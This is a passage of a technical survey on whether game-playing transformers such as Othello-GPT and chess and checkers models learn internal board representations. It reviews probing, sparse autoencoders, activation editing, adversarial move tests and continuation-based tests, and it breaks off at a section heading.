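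The main result has held up well. Hazineh and colleagues trained an Othello network from scratch, and their probes reached at most 75.8% accuracy with black and white labels and 99.5% with mine and yours. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.5% for a new linear probe on 58,000 positions from 1,000 games. These scores are per square, so 99.5% accuracy on a 64-square board means about one wrong square for every three boards.

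### Chess and checkers

Othello-GPT's best results come from random games rather than human championship games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship set was too small, so he trained two networks on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many. The networks received ordinary chess notation one character at a time, so they also had to learn which characters make up a move.

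Each chess square can be in 13 states, because it may hold any of six kinds of piece in two colours or be empty. Karvonen trained linear probes on 10,000 games that the networks had not seen and tested them on another 10,000:

| Network | Legal moves | Squares read correctly | Same design, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.6% | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| 16 layers | 99.8% | 99.6% | 74.7% |

The untrained scores look high partly because at least half the squares in any chess position are empty. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the smaller network but not until around layer 12 in the larger one. Karvonen had expected a network to compute the board state as early as possible and use its remaining layers to choose a move.

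He trained one set of probes on positions before White's moves and another on positions before Black's. White pieces are always "mine" in the first set and always "yours" in the second, so within each set, labelling pieces by colour is equivalent to labelling them as "mine" or "yours". The accuracies are good evidence that piece positions are linearly decodable, but they do not show which of the two codings the chess networks use.

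The results for checkers are much weaker. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained networks on 22,607 human games and tested linear probes on the 32 squares where pieces can stand. Probe accuracy peaked at 86.6% in an eight-layer network, compared with 75.7% in an untrained one. In a one-layer network, training lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 72.6%.

Joshi and colleagues also trained an eight-layer network on 16 million random checkers games. Over 100 sampled games, it produced only about a hundred valid moves in total before making errors, compared with 4,808 for the network trained on human games. Yet probe accuracy was slightly higher for the network trained on random games, at 87.2%. The move scoring was harsh, since one wrong character ended a game, and Joshi and colleagues call their evidence a weak signal. Still, a probe can evidently read much of the board from a network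 that produces few legal moves.

### Features found without board labels

A probe finds what its labels tell it to look for. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used a method that consults the board only afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a few items in a large dictionary of directions:

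x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ measures how strongly it is present. For most inputs, fᵢ is zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few directions and involves no information about boards.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on activations from after the sixth layer, with dictionaries of up to 8,192 features. They compared these features with a catalogue of board properties, such as "there is a knight on f3", and found the feature that detected each property best. "Coverage" is the average F1 score of these features. They also selected features that, when active, correctly indicated some property at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games, and used them to reconstruct the boards in 1,000 other games.

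| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The high reconstruction scores make it hard to argue that the board appears only because a probe was trained on board labels. An autoencoder trained without those labels produced features from which a simple rule could reconstruct most of the position, and the same procedure failed almost completely on untrained networks.

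The coverage scores fit less well with the idea that the network keeps a list of 64 entries, because usually no single feature matched a given piece on a given square. A feature that responds to a common arrangement of pieces can be a reliable sign of several pieces at once, and the board can then be recovered from many such features together. The direction a linear probe finds for D5 may likewise be a sum of more specific patterns.

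Many of the other features tracked only surface properties of the input, such as the presence of certain tokens. Some chess features instead detected a relation, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. As in Othello, the features the researchers could interpret were typically relative to the player to move. But the researchers drew up the catalogue themselves, so their scores miss any feature that matches nothing in it.

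### Comparing models with one another

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard tried to do without probes. They trained seven language models on Othello records: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", by which they mean that a model identifies the right board positions without data linking moves to boards. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probe results.

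They instead measured how closely a linear map can match one model's activations to another's. They gave the same games to two models, collected the final-layer activations F₁ and F₂, and looked for a linear map W that makes WF₁ as close as possible to F₂. In the supervised version, they fitted W using pairs of activations from the same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, they did not use these pairs. They trained a second network to distinguish the mapped activations of one model from the real activations of the other, trained W to make this harder, and refined the match in further steps. The final score is the average cosine similarity between the matched activations, where 100% means that they point in the same direction.

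The unsupervised scores for pairs of models ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%. The calculation never uses the board, and the paper's tables of results contain no separate test behind the 99% figure. The scores show that two models arrange their states similarly. Two models would also have something in common if they tracked only the number of moves played and the latest move, or only the legal moves.

The choice of models weakens the case further. Yuan and Søgaard compared versions trained on only 20,000 games, and these still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on random games. If these models agree closely, at least part of their agreement is probably about something other than a correct board.

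Even a perfect match between models would not settle what their states are about, because games about different things can have the same structure, as tic-tac-toe and the game of making 15 do. For random Othello games, a method using only the games' structure also could not, even in principle, do better than chance at choosing among four orientations of the board, because of the board's symmetries.

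In the examples Yuan and Søgaard show, the square whose internal vector was closest to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board. This suggests that the models learned something about which squares are neighbours, which is less than tracking the discs on them.

### How much of the work does the probe do?

*How High Is 0.6?* cites the data-processing inequality, by which processing an input can lose information about a target but never add any. Othello-GPT therefore cannot add to the information about the board already in the moves, but it can make that information easier to read. Any argument that the model represents the board because the board can be decoded from its activations must rest on how easy that decoding is.

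The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the objection that the nonlinear probe in the original experiment may have computed the board itself. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network, so it could not work out the flips from just any encoding of the moves. But an untrained network may scramble the order of the moves so badly that no small probe could recover it. The comparison therefore cannot rule out that training taught the network to preserve the list of moves clearly, while the probe still worked out the flips.

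An untrained network can also be a misleading baseline. Nanda and colleagues report only about 35% accuracy for theirs, which is worse than calling every square empty, so beating it means little. When Li and colleagues plotted their probes' weights, with one point per square, the trained network's points formed a rough grid and the untrained network's formed a jumbled one. Some of that apparent geometry must come from the board labels or the moves, because the untrained network had learned nothing.

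Limiting the probe's capacity is a better answer. The colour of a disc is not generally a linear function of the moves, so if a linear probe reads it almost perfectly, the network must have done most of the nonlinear computation. The result of Nanda and colleagues therefore matters for more than its choice of labels. A linear probe needs 98,304 weights to read 64 squares, but extra weights do not let it multiply activations together.

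The same restriction can make a probe miss information that is present, as happened when the linear probes for black and white failed although the activations held the information in a slightly different form. Li and colleagues found that larger nonlinear probes were more accurate, but the data don't show how large a probe can be before it starts computing the board itself instead of reading it from the activations.

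Another approach is to ask how much of the score needs any flips at all. *How High Is 0.6?* sets a floor, the accuracy available from simple facts about the input, and a ceiling, the accuracy available from the whole input. It then calculates

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the floor is the accuracy possible from knowing only where the players placed their discs, without tracking flips. The linear probe for black and white scores 74.5%, which is below the floor, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. The probe for mine and yours scores 98.6%. This is 92% of the way from the floor to the ceiling of 100%, which implies a floor of a little over 80%.

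That floor is higher than the 75% or so that probes get from untrained networks, so an untrained network is too easy a baseline. The checkers result, 87% against 76%, needs a similar check before it can be treated as strong evidence, because a reader of a checkers record can fill in many squares just by noting where pieces started and where they last moved.

Control tasks address a different danger, that the probe memorises its labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 that researchers retrain the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns these as well as the real ones, it is flexible enough to memorise, and its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. In Othello, testing on new games already gives some protection against memorising, because long games rarely repeat. The greater danger is that the probe computes the board itself by following the rules,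 and arbitrary labels do not test for that because no rule generates them.

A more useful control for Othello would apply the wrong rules to the same moves, for example by never flipping discs or by using one of the variants in *MetaOthello*. If a probe of the same size could read the resulting wrong board from the same activations as well as it reads the correct one, little of its accuracy on the correct board could be attributed to the network. Much lower accuracy on the wrong board would suggest that the probe reads the correct board well because the network was trained on games that follow the correct rules.

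### Decodable without being used

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* asks whether Othello-GPT exploits superficial statistics or continuously maintains an internal representation of the board. A successful probe does not settle this question, because even if the network computes the whole board itself, the board could be a by-product, and the network could predict its moves in some other way.

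Hazineh and colleagues found a possible case. Their smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of deeper ones. But when they altered the board features in a one-layer network, its predictions did not change accordingly. Only the final linear step comes after that layer, which leaves little opportunity to work out legal moves from the board.

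The chess evidence is harder to dismiss. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and tested them against adversaries that played legal moves to try to make the models reply with illegal ones. One adversary chose moves that maximized the errors in a linear probe's reading of the board. If the models relied on the board that the probe reads, this should have been effective. For all twelve models trained on random games, it worked less well than choosing legal moves at random. Against the model trained in the ordinary way on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54% of games, compared with 67% for random moves.

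Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of their models. But their probes read the last layer, and a network might use its board in an earlier one. In the eight-layer Othello network of Hazineh and colleagues, probes were close to their most accurate in the last two layers. Changing the board in those layers didn't affect the next move, but changing it in the middle layers did.

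## Changing the board inside the model

To test whether a network uses the board that a probe reads, researchers edit the board features while the network runs and check whether its predicted moves change to match. For example, when Black opens with C5, the disc on D5 turns black and White can reply on C4, C6 or E6. An experimenter can keep the same list of moves but change the activations so that a probe reads D5 as white. On that board, White could play on B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5, but not C6. If the network now predicts those five moves, its predictions depend on the feature that the probe reads. If it still predicts C4, C6 and E6, the feature may be a by-product that the network doesn't use.

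### Two ways to flip a disc

The network predicts the next move from the last layer's vector for the latest move, so Li and colleagues edited only the vectors for that move. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the move list as usual, up to a chosen layer.
2. Apply the two-layer probe to the latest move's vector x, and calculate a loss that measures how far the probe's reading is from the target board B′, which differs from the real board on one square.
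3. Change x slightly in the direction that lowers this loss fastest, and repeat several times.
4. Let the next layer compute its output from the edited vector, edit that output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.

The third step uses the formula

x′ = x − α ∂Loss(probe(x), B′)/∂x

where α sets the size of the change. When researchers train a probe, they adjust its weights to fit the activations. Here they hold the probe fixed and adjust the activations to fit the board they want.

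The edit has to continue through several layers because later layers also draw on the vectors for earlier moves, which still carry information about the real board. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the sixth layer restored its original colour. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the disc kept its new colour. They got the best results by editing the last five of the eight layers. Starting earlier meant editing layers that did not yet contain a reliable board. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe read the new board, but too few layers remained to compute the new moves.

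Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition in each layer. Their linear probe has a direction for each square in each state. To turn D5 from "yours" into "mine", they add the direction for "D5 is mine":

x′ = x + α p(D5, mine)

They can also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty".

### How well the edits work

Both teams scored an edit by comparing the network's predictions with the moves that the edited board would allow. If the edited board allows N moves, call that set L′, and let T be the network's N most probable moves. The error score is the number of false positives plus the number of false negatives:

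errors = |T \ L′| + |L′ \ T|

In the D5 example, N is 5. Without an edit, the network's top five would be C4, C6, E6 and two squares to which it gives almost no probability. C6 would be a false positive, and there would be two to six errors in total, depending on the two extra squares.

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits to boards reachable through legal play and 1,000 to unreachable boards. Nanda and colleagues used 1,000 test cases.

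| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Vector addition, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector addition, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Because T and L′ are the same size, T leaves out a right move for every wrong one it includes, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per board over 1,000 boards means about 60 wrong moves, so the predictions were perfect on at least about 940 of the reachable boards. By the same reasoning, they were perfect on at least about 970 of the unreachable ones.

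The task is a little easier than these figures suggest, because an edit changed the legal-move set by only 2.12 moves on average and the scoring method gives the network the correct number of moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* used a stricter rule, counting a move as predicted if its probability is above 1%. The errors were still close to zero, even when several squares changed at once. However, the experimenters tried every combination of ten edit strengths on each test board, so this result is closer to the best that edits can achieve than to a typical one.

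Vector addition also works late in the game, when the network often finds legal moves in other ways. Nanda and colleagues found that it reduced errors from 1.988 to 0.112 after move 30.

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin went further and replaced the whole board. Baldwin chose a board from a different game, used the probe's weights in reverse to calculate a vector from which the probe would read that board, and overwrote the network's vector with it. Overwriting can destroy anything in the original vector that the probe does not capture. In an example with ten moves of input, the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board, although its probabilities were imperfect.

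Baldwin also changed the turn from White's to Black's in the first layer. Later layers then rebuilt most of the board from Black's point of view, with some mistakes, and the network predicted nearly the right set of moves, plus two illegal ones.

### Deleting a chess piece

In chess, Karvonen deleted pieces from the model's internal board. He let the network choose a move, then subtracted from its activations the direction for the piece it was about to move. If the network was about to play a pawn from c2 to c3, for instance, he subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2". He then sampled five new moves, and repeated the procedure for 5,000 positions.

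| Network | Legal on the edited board, no edit | Legal on the edited board, with edit | Legal on the real board, with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

The improvement in legal moves is less impressive than it looks, because Karvonen always deleted a piece that the network was about to move. An edit that only stopped the network from moving that piece would raise the rate of legal moves a lot, even if it changed nothing else about the board inside the model.

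The last column is more informative. In the 16-layer network, 92.0% of moves were legal with the piece gone, but only 85.4% were legal with it still there. So at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only if the piece had disappeared, such as a queen moving to c2, the pawn's old square. For the eight-layer network, it was at least 8.6%. We wouldn't expect such queen moves from a network that had only stopped moving the pawn.

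The chess edits are also less precise than the Othello ones. When Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe's readings of other pawns became less distinct. He got about 98% legal moves when he searched for an edit strength that worked for each move, but selecting strengths this way makes the figure only an upper limit.

### Does the edit change the board or just the moves?

Perhaps the added vector has nothing to do with a board and acts directly on the predicted moves. The direction for "D5 is mine" might simply raise the probabilities of B5, D3 and F5. If so, the last layer should be a good place to add it, since the network computes its predictions directly from there. Karvonen's tests on single layers of the eight-layer network show the opposite:

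| Layer edited | Legal moves on the edited board | Change from no edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 points |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 points |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 points |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 points |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 points |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 points |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 points |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 points |

Without an edit, 41.0% of moves were already legal on the edited board, so editing the last layer achieved almost nothing. In about 28,000 tests, Baldwin's replacement boards also worked best in the middle of the network, after layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate after layer 6. An edit evidently needs some later layers to turn the new board into moves.

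The effect of an edit also depends on the rest of the board, as the rules require. Li and colleagues took the network's most probable move, edited one square at a time and measured how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. When a move would trap several discs in a row, only the nearest one mattered. This matches the rules, because if a disc further along changed sides, the move would still trap the discs before it. If a move trapped discs along two lines, editing one line did not remove the move from the network's predictions. A vector that always raised or lowered the same moves would not produce this pattern.

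### Boards that no game can reach

The edited board in the D5 example cannot occur in a legal game. It has five discs, so there has been only one move. That move must have been C5, which always turns D5 black. But the rules still determine what White could play on it, because a move's legality depends only on the discs along the lines from the empty square where the player places a disc.

Write V for the function that takes any arrangement of discs and a player to move, and returns the legal moves. For every legal list of moves h,

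L(h) = V(φ(h))

where L(h) is the set of legal next moves and φ(h) is the position. Training tests the network only on legal lists, so it rewards agreement with V on reachable boards and is indifferent to what happens elsewhere. After an edit to an unreachable board, there is no list h that leads there, and L gives no answer. V does, and the network's predictions match it almost perfectly.

This is a problem for the view that the states represent classes of histories. If an edit produces a reachable board, defenders of this view can say that the network now represents the game as belonging to the wrong class and predicts the moves that follow games in that class. But no game leads to an unreachable board, so its class is empty and there are no subsequent moves for the network to predict correctly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* takes the edits to show that the network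 has learned a model that represents the board state, and the unreachable boards are the best evidence for that description.

Other experiments probably included such boards. As long as nobody passes, Black moves when the number of discs is even and White when it is odd. Erasing a disc breaks this pattern, so when Nanda and colleagues erased one, many of the resulting boards were probably unreachable. *Tensor Product Representation Probes* accepted an edited board as legal if it had no disconnected groups of discs. The D5 board would pass that check because its five discs form a single group.

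The lower error on unreachable boards, 0.06 against 0.12, does not mean much, because the difference is about 30 wrong moves in 1,000 cases and the two sets of boards may not have been equally difficult.

### Recombining familiar signals

A defender of history classes can reply that the edited boards are less strange than they seem. White may play B5 on the edited board because C5 is "yours" and D5 is "mine". That pattern appeared many times in training with different discs elsewhere, so only the combination of lines is new. On this view, the network has a separate signal for each square, and each signal is about its own class of histories. An edit switches one signal, and later layers combine it with the others as usual. Similarly, someone who understands "round" and "square" can combine them into "round square", even though nothing fits that description.

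I think this explains why the edits succeed, but it also implies that the network has the parts of a position and uses the relations between them. Signals can recombine like this only if the network distinguishes the states of different squares and then checks them along the board's lines.

The signals for different squares are not completely separate either. In one of Baldwin's tests, changing A1 from white to black should have left the legal moves unchanged. But after the edit, the probe also read B2 as black, and the network wrongly gave B4 a low probability. This prediction fitted the board the probe read rather than the one Baldwin intended. Baldwin could not tell whether the network links the two squares or the probe had learned to use B2 as a clue to A1.

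*Tensor Product Representation Probes* found more shared structure. Its probe builds the direction for "D5 is mine" from one vector for D5 and another for "mine", and uses the same "mine" vector for every square. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, it read about 99% of squares correctly, and edits based on it worked about as well as ordinary ones. This is evidence against the model using 64 unrelated signals, one for each square, although the paper does not claim that the network itself stores the board in the same form as the probe.

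*MetaOthello* trained networks on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which a player removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. A probe trained on Othello boards could edit boards in the variant almost as well as a probe trained on the variant itself.

The histories after which D5 is "mine" differ between these games. So do the moves that a disc on D5 makes possible, because the variant lets a player move next to any of their own discs. The two cases share the disc on D5. A larger class of histories could cover both games, but the only obvious reason to group them is that they leave D5 in the same state. The directions for the two games were similar but not identical, so this supports the view that they represent the board position but does not settle it.

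A more general worry is that an edited vector may be unlike any that a real game produces. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing a world model on activations that real inputs don't produce, since a causal claim should hold there too. But such a test may also trigger processing that the network rarely uses in ordinary games. The edits show that a board feature can control the predictions, but not how often it does so without intervention.

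### Chess models under attack

Balogh and Jelasity reached a much more sceptical conclusion without editing any activations. They used 24 chess models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training goals. Each model had 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Three datasets contained random games, and the others contained games by people or chess engines. The first goal was ordinary next-token prediction, and the second was to give equal probability to every legal next token. The third and fourth repeated these goals but added a linear board probe, trained together with the model.

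Each model played Black against an adversary. Each game began with ten moves from a training game, and the adversary won if the model's most probable reply was illegal. The most effective adversary looked ahead and chose the move that gave some illegal reply the highest probability.

The model trained in the ordinary way on 10 million random games chose legal moves 99.86% of the time in normal test games. The adversary beat it in 97.2% of games, and no other model trained on random games did better. The adversary won about half of those games because the model wrongly predicted that the game was over. A model trained on 16 million human games lost slightly under 40% of games, but 86% when they began with 60 random moves.

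Balogh and Jelasity give several reasons for their conclusion that the decoded boards play no causal role in most of the models:

- The adversary that tried to confuse the board probe succeeded in doing so, yet random moves beat the models trained on random games more often.
- Training a probe together with the model made the decoded board almost perfect on the larger datasets, but hardly reduced the failures. For the 10 million random games, the adversary's success rate was 97.6% with the probe and 97.2% without it.
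- The gradients for reading the board and for predicting the next token were nearly perpendicular in every model. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase an error fastest, so a change that made the probe's reading worse would barely affect the predicted move.
- Many models suddenly became unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest training games. A board representation that did not depend on the length of the game should have carried on working.

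The paper gives two opposite descriptions of another measurement, which covers the illegal moves that models made against the adversary that targeted the probe. According to the table's caption, the values are the share of these moves that would be legal on the board that the probe read, but according to the main text, they are the share that would also be illegal on that board. The values run from 2% to 19% for the three largest datasets.

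Only the caption fits the conclusion. If few illegal moves were legal on the decoded board, the models were not simply following a mistaken board. On the main text's reading, more than 80% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board, which would suggest that the models did follow it. The caption also fits the probes' accuracy. With a nearly perfect probe, nearly every illegal move should also be illegal on the decoded board, and the model trained on human games, which has such a probe, has a value of just 2.3%. The models trained on the smallest datasets have much higher values, from 26% to 58%, so the argument is weaker for them.

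### Last layers and middle layers

These results conflict with the successful edits less than they seem to. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, and the linear step that follows it cannot compute whether another piece blocks a bishop's path. If a network uses a board to find its moves, it must do so earlier, and the board that a probe can still read at the end may be left over. Making that probe fail would then have little effect on the predictions, and the two gradients would be unrelated, even if the network relied on its board in the middle layers. The choice of layer also had a large effect on Karvonen's edits, which gave 85.5% legal moves at the best layer and 42.5% at the last.

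Another reason the perpendicular gradients are weak evidence is that the vectors have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are usually almost perpendicular. The finding shows that the two tasks have no special alignment in the last layer, but it doesn't show that the model handles them separately throughout.

Balogh and Jelasity also labelled pieces as white or black, whereas Nanda and colleagues and Karvonen labelled them relative to the player to move. *How High Is 0.6?* found that in Othello, a linear probe for absolute colour does no better than a reader who knows only where players placed their discs. Attacking such a probe would therefore reveal little about how the network itself represents the board.

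In chess, though, I suspect the labels matter less than the layer. Pieces never change colour, and the probes Balogh and Jelasity trained together with their models read absolute colour almost perfectly. The adversary also always played White, so whenever it used the probe, "white" and "yours" meant the same thing. The labels could still have affected the directions the probe learned, because it was trained on positions with either side to move.

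The training data probably does not explain the disagreement. Balogh and Jelasity took their 16 million human games from the same collection that Karvonen used, and his edits worked on models trained on those games.

Untrained position vectors could also explain the sudden failures after move 150. The GPT-2 design learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for places that no training game reaches. After move 150, the network adds these untrained vectors to its input, which could disrupt an otherwise sound method of tracking the board. The failures still show that whatever method the models learned does not extend to longer games.

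The result from joint training is more robust. It shows that a model can represent the board almost perfectly and still make illegal moves about as often as before. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make the more general point that one part of a layer may contain a world model while the output depends only on another part.

A model can also make an illegal move when it represents the board correctly. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors by type, and among the most common were attempts to move a piece that could not move, for example because it was blocked or could not stop a check. A model could make these errors because it represents the board wrongly or because it applies the rules wrongly to a correct board. Moving a piece from an empty square, or moving an opponent's piece, would point more clearly to a mistaken board.

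A direct test would combine the two methods. Researchers could take positions in which an adversary had forced the model to make an illegal move, read the board from the middle layers, and correct any wrong squares. If the model then chose a legal move, the wrong squares probably caused the error. If the board was already right, or correcting it made no difference, the error would come from how the model gets from the board to a move, or from a process that does not use the board.

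## Whether the model keeps the whole position or only enough to find legal moves

White has the same three replies whether Black opens with C5 or D6, so a network that had to predict only White's reply could treat the two openings as the same. If Othello-GPT's states group games this way throughout, they represent sets of legal moves rather than the board. Games can also reach the same position by transposition, as C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5 do, and a network that tracks positions should predict the same moves after both.

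### Comparing whole continuations

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for each question. The tests are based only on which continuations of a game the network allows, not on its activations. A network allows a continuation if it gives every move in the sequence a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in these experiments.

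A simplified Connect-4 shows why checking only the next move is not enough to tell whether a model tracks the game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it doesn't track the game at all. A test can reveal this only with continuations long enough to fill a column.

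The tests therefore use continuations that separate two positions. Every move in such a continuation is legal from both positions except the last, which is legal only from the first. For example, "C6 D6" separates the openings C5 and D6. White can play C6 in either game, but Black can then play D6 only in the first, because D6 is already occupied in the second. Vafa and colleagues call the set of these continuations the Myhill–Nerode boundary, after a theorem about finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. In Othello, two positions that differ only in discs that can no longer affect which moves are legal have an empty boundary, so these tests can't distinguish them.

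Let F(h) be the legal continuations of the move list h, and F̂(h) the ones that the network allows. Let B be the true boundary between the positions that h₁ and h₂ reach, and B̂ the boundary implied by the network. The scores are

precision = |B̂ ∩ (F(h₁) \ F(h₂))| / |B̂|

recall = |B ∩ (F̂(h₁) \ F̂(h₂))| / |B|

Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes. When the two move lists are transpositions, meaning they reach the same position, there are no real distinctions, so precision is 1 if the network makes none and 0 if it makes any. Vafa and colleagues call this score compression precision and checked it by sampling 30 complete continuations for each comparison.

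They ran each test 1,000 times on the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained:

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games treats different move orders that reach the same position alike in nearly all cases, so the states behind its predictions do not represent the exact list of moves. The network trained on championship games does no better at this than an untrained one.

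Vafa and colleagues also had the networks generate games, sometimes replacing a move with a different legal one. Without replacements, all the championship network's games were legal. When each move had a 1% chance of being randomly replaced, only 66% were legal, and at a 10% chance, only 5% were. At the 1% rate, more than half of 60-move games would have no replacements, so only about a quarter of the games with at least one stayed legal. At least 96% of the games from the network trained on random games were legal at every rate tested, even when half the moves were replaced.

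The championship network's compression score of zero is probably too low. Good players avoid many legal moves, so the network may be correct to give a legal move a probability below 1%. The order of moves may also carry information about the players, in which case even an ideal predictor would give different forecasts after two move orders that reach the same position. If it gave a move 1.1% after one order and 0.9% after the other, the test could count this as a failure. These possibilities don't explain the replacement results as well, because there the network made illegal moves.

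*From States to Dynamics* concludes from this work that a model can predict legal moves and encode the board almost perfectly while probably memorising the statistics of its training sequences. The championship network is a poor example of this, because it already did much worse than the random-game network on the older measures of legal-move prediction and how well probes could read the board.

Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for random walks through Manhattan. Nearly all its predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time. They also measured compression precision, which is how often the network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place. It was 1.00 when they compared single turns but 0.50 for longer continuations. A network can therefore encode a location accurately and still allow different continuations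 depending on the route taken there.

### Rereading the moves

The high distinction scores do not show that the random-game network's state after C5 differs from its state after D6. A transformer can process the whole list again at every move, so it could represent the two openings identically at first and still compute later that D6 is legal in only one of them.

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a network allows exactly the legal next moves after every list of moves, it also allows exactly the legal continuations of any length. Real networks only come close to this. *From States to Dynamics* found that the probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

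*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some kinds of sequence, a standard network can predict every next token correctly even though its final vector lacks information needed to predict later ones. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training goal to make a transformer summarise the past. The network must also predict its next final vector from its current one and the next token. A network that met both goals perfectly would need a final vector with enough information to predict the whole future, so if trained on Othello, it could not give C5 and D6 the same final vector.

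Some evidence suggests that how much of the past a network has access to affects what it learns. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the orbits of planets. Networks given many earlier positions fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve. Networks given only the most recent positions instead developed representations of gravitational force, and so predicted the orbit from the planet's current state.

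### Learning from arbitrary labels

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues looked for the distinctions a network makes in a different way, by seeing how it generalises from a few examples. They call their method an inductive bias probe, though unlike the probes discussed so far it does not read activations. For Othello it works like this:

1. Give every position a label, 0 or 1, by tossing a coin. Move lists that reach the same position get the same label.
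2. Fine-tune the network, meaning train it further, on 100 labelled lists.
3. Have it label other lists.
4. Repeat this for 100 sets of labels, starting from the original network each time, and compare the labels it gives to pairs of lists.

Write m̂_D(h) for the label that the network gives to list h after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

R-IB = P(m̂_D(h) = m̂_D(h′) | φ(h) = φ(h′))

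D-IB = 1 − P(m̂_D(h) = m̂_D(h′) | φ(h) ≠ φ(h′))

R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is high if the network usually gives transpositions the same label. D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is high if the network doesn't systematically give different positions the same label. Two coin tosses agree half the time, so even an ideal network would give many pairs of different positions the same label. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative.

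In a random sample, two move lists nearly always contain the same set of moves if they reach the same position and a different set if they don't, so a network could do well just by noticing which squares had been played. The researchers therefore used 210 openings made up of the same ten moves in different orders, together with the shorter move lists that begin them.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
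|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

"Pretrained" here means trained to predict Othello moves before fine-tuning. Pretraining made no real difference to how consistently the transformer labelled transpositions, but made it more likely to treat different positions alike. The other networks, which all carry forward a running summary of the sequence, became more consistent on transpositions but also worse at telling different positions apart.

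Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping positions by their legal moves, so they separated pairs of different positions that had the same legal moves from pairs that didn't. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the others. D-IB was also lower for pairs with the same legal moves in the other four networks.

They also fine-tuned networks to output the board. In the example they picture, the network gets some squares wrong, but its board has exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They report that this happened frequently, and conclude that the model often recovers "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves.

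### Is the content just the legal-move set?

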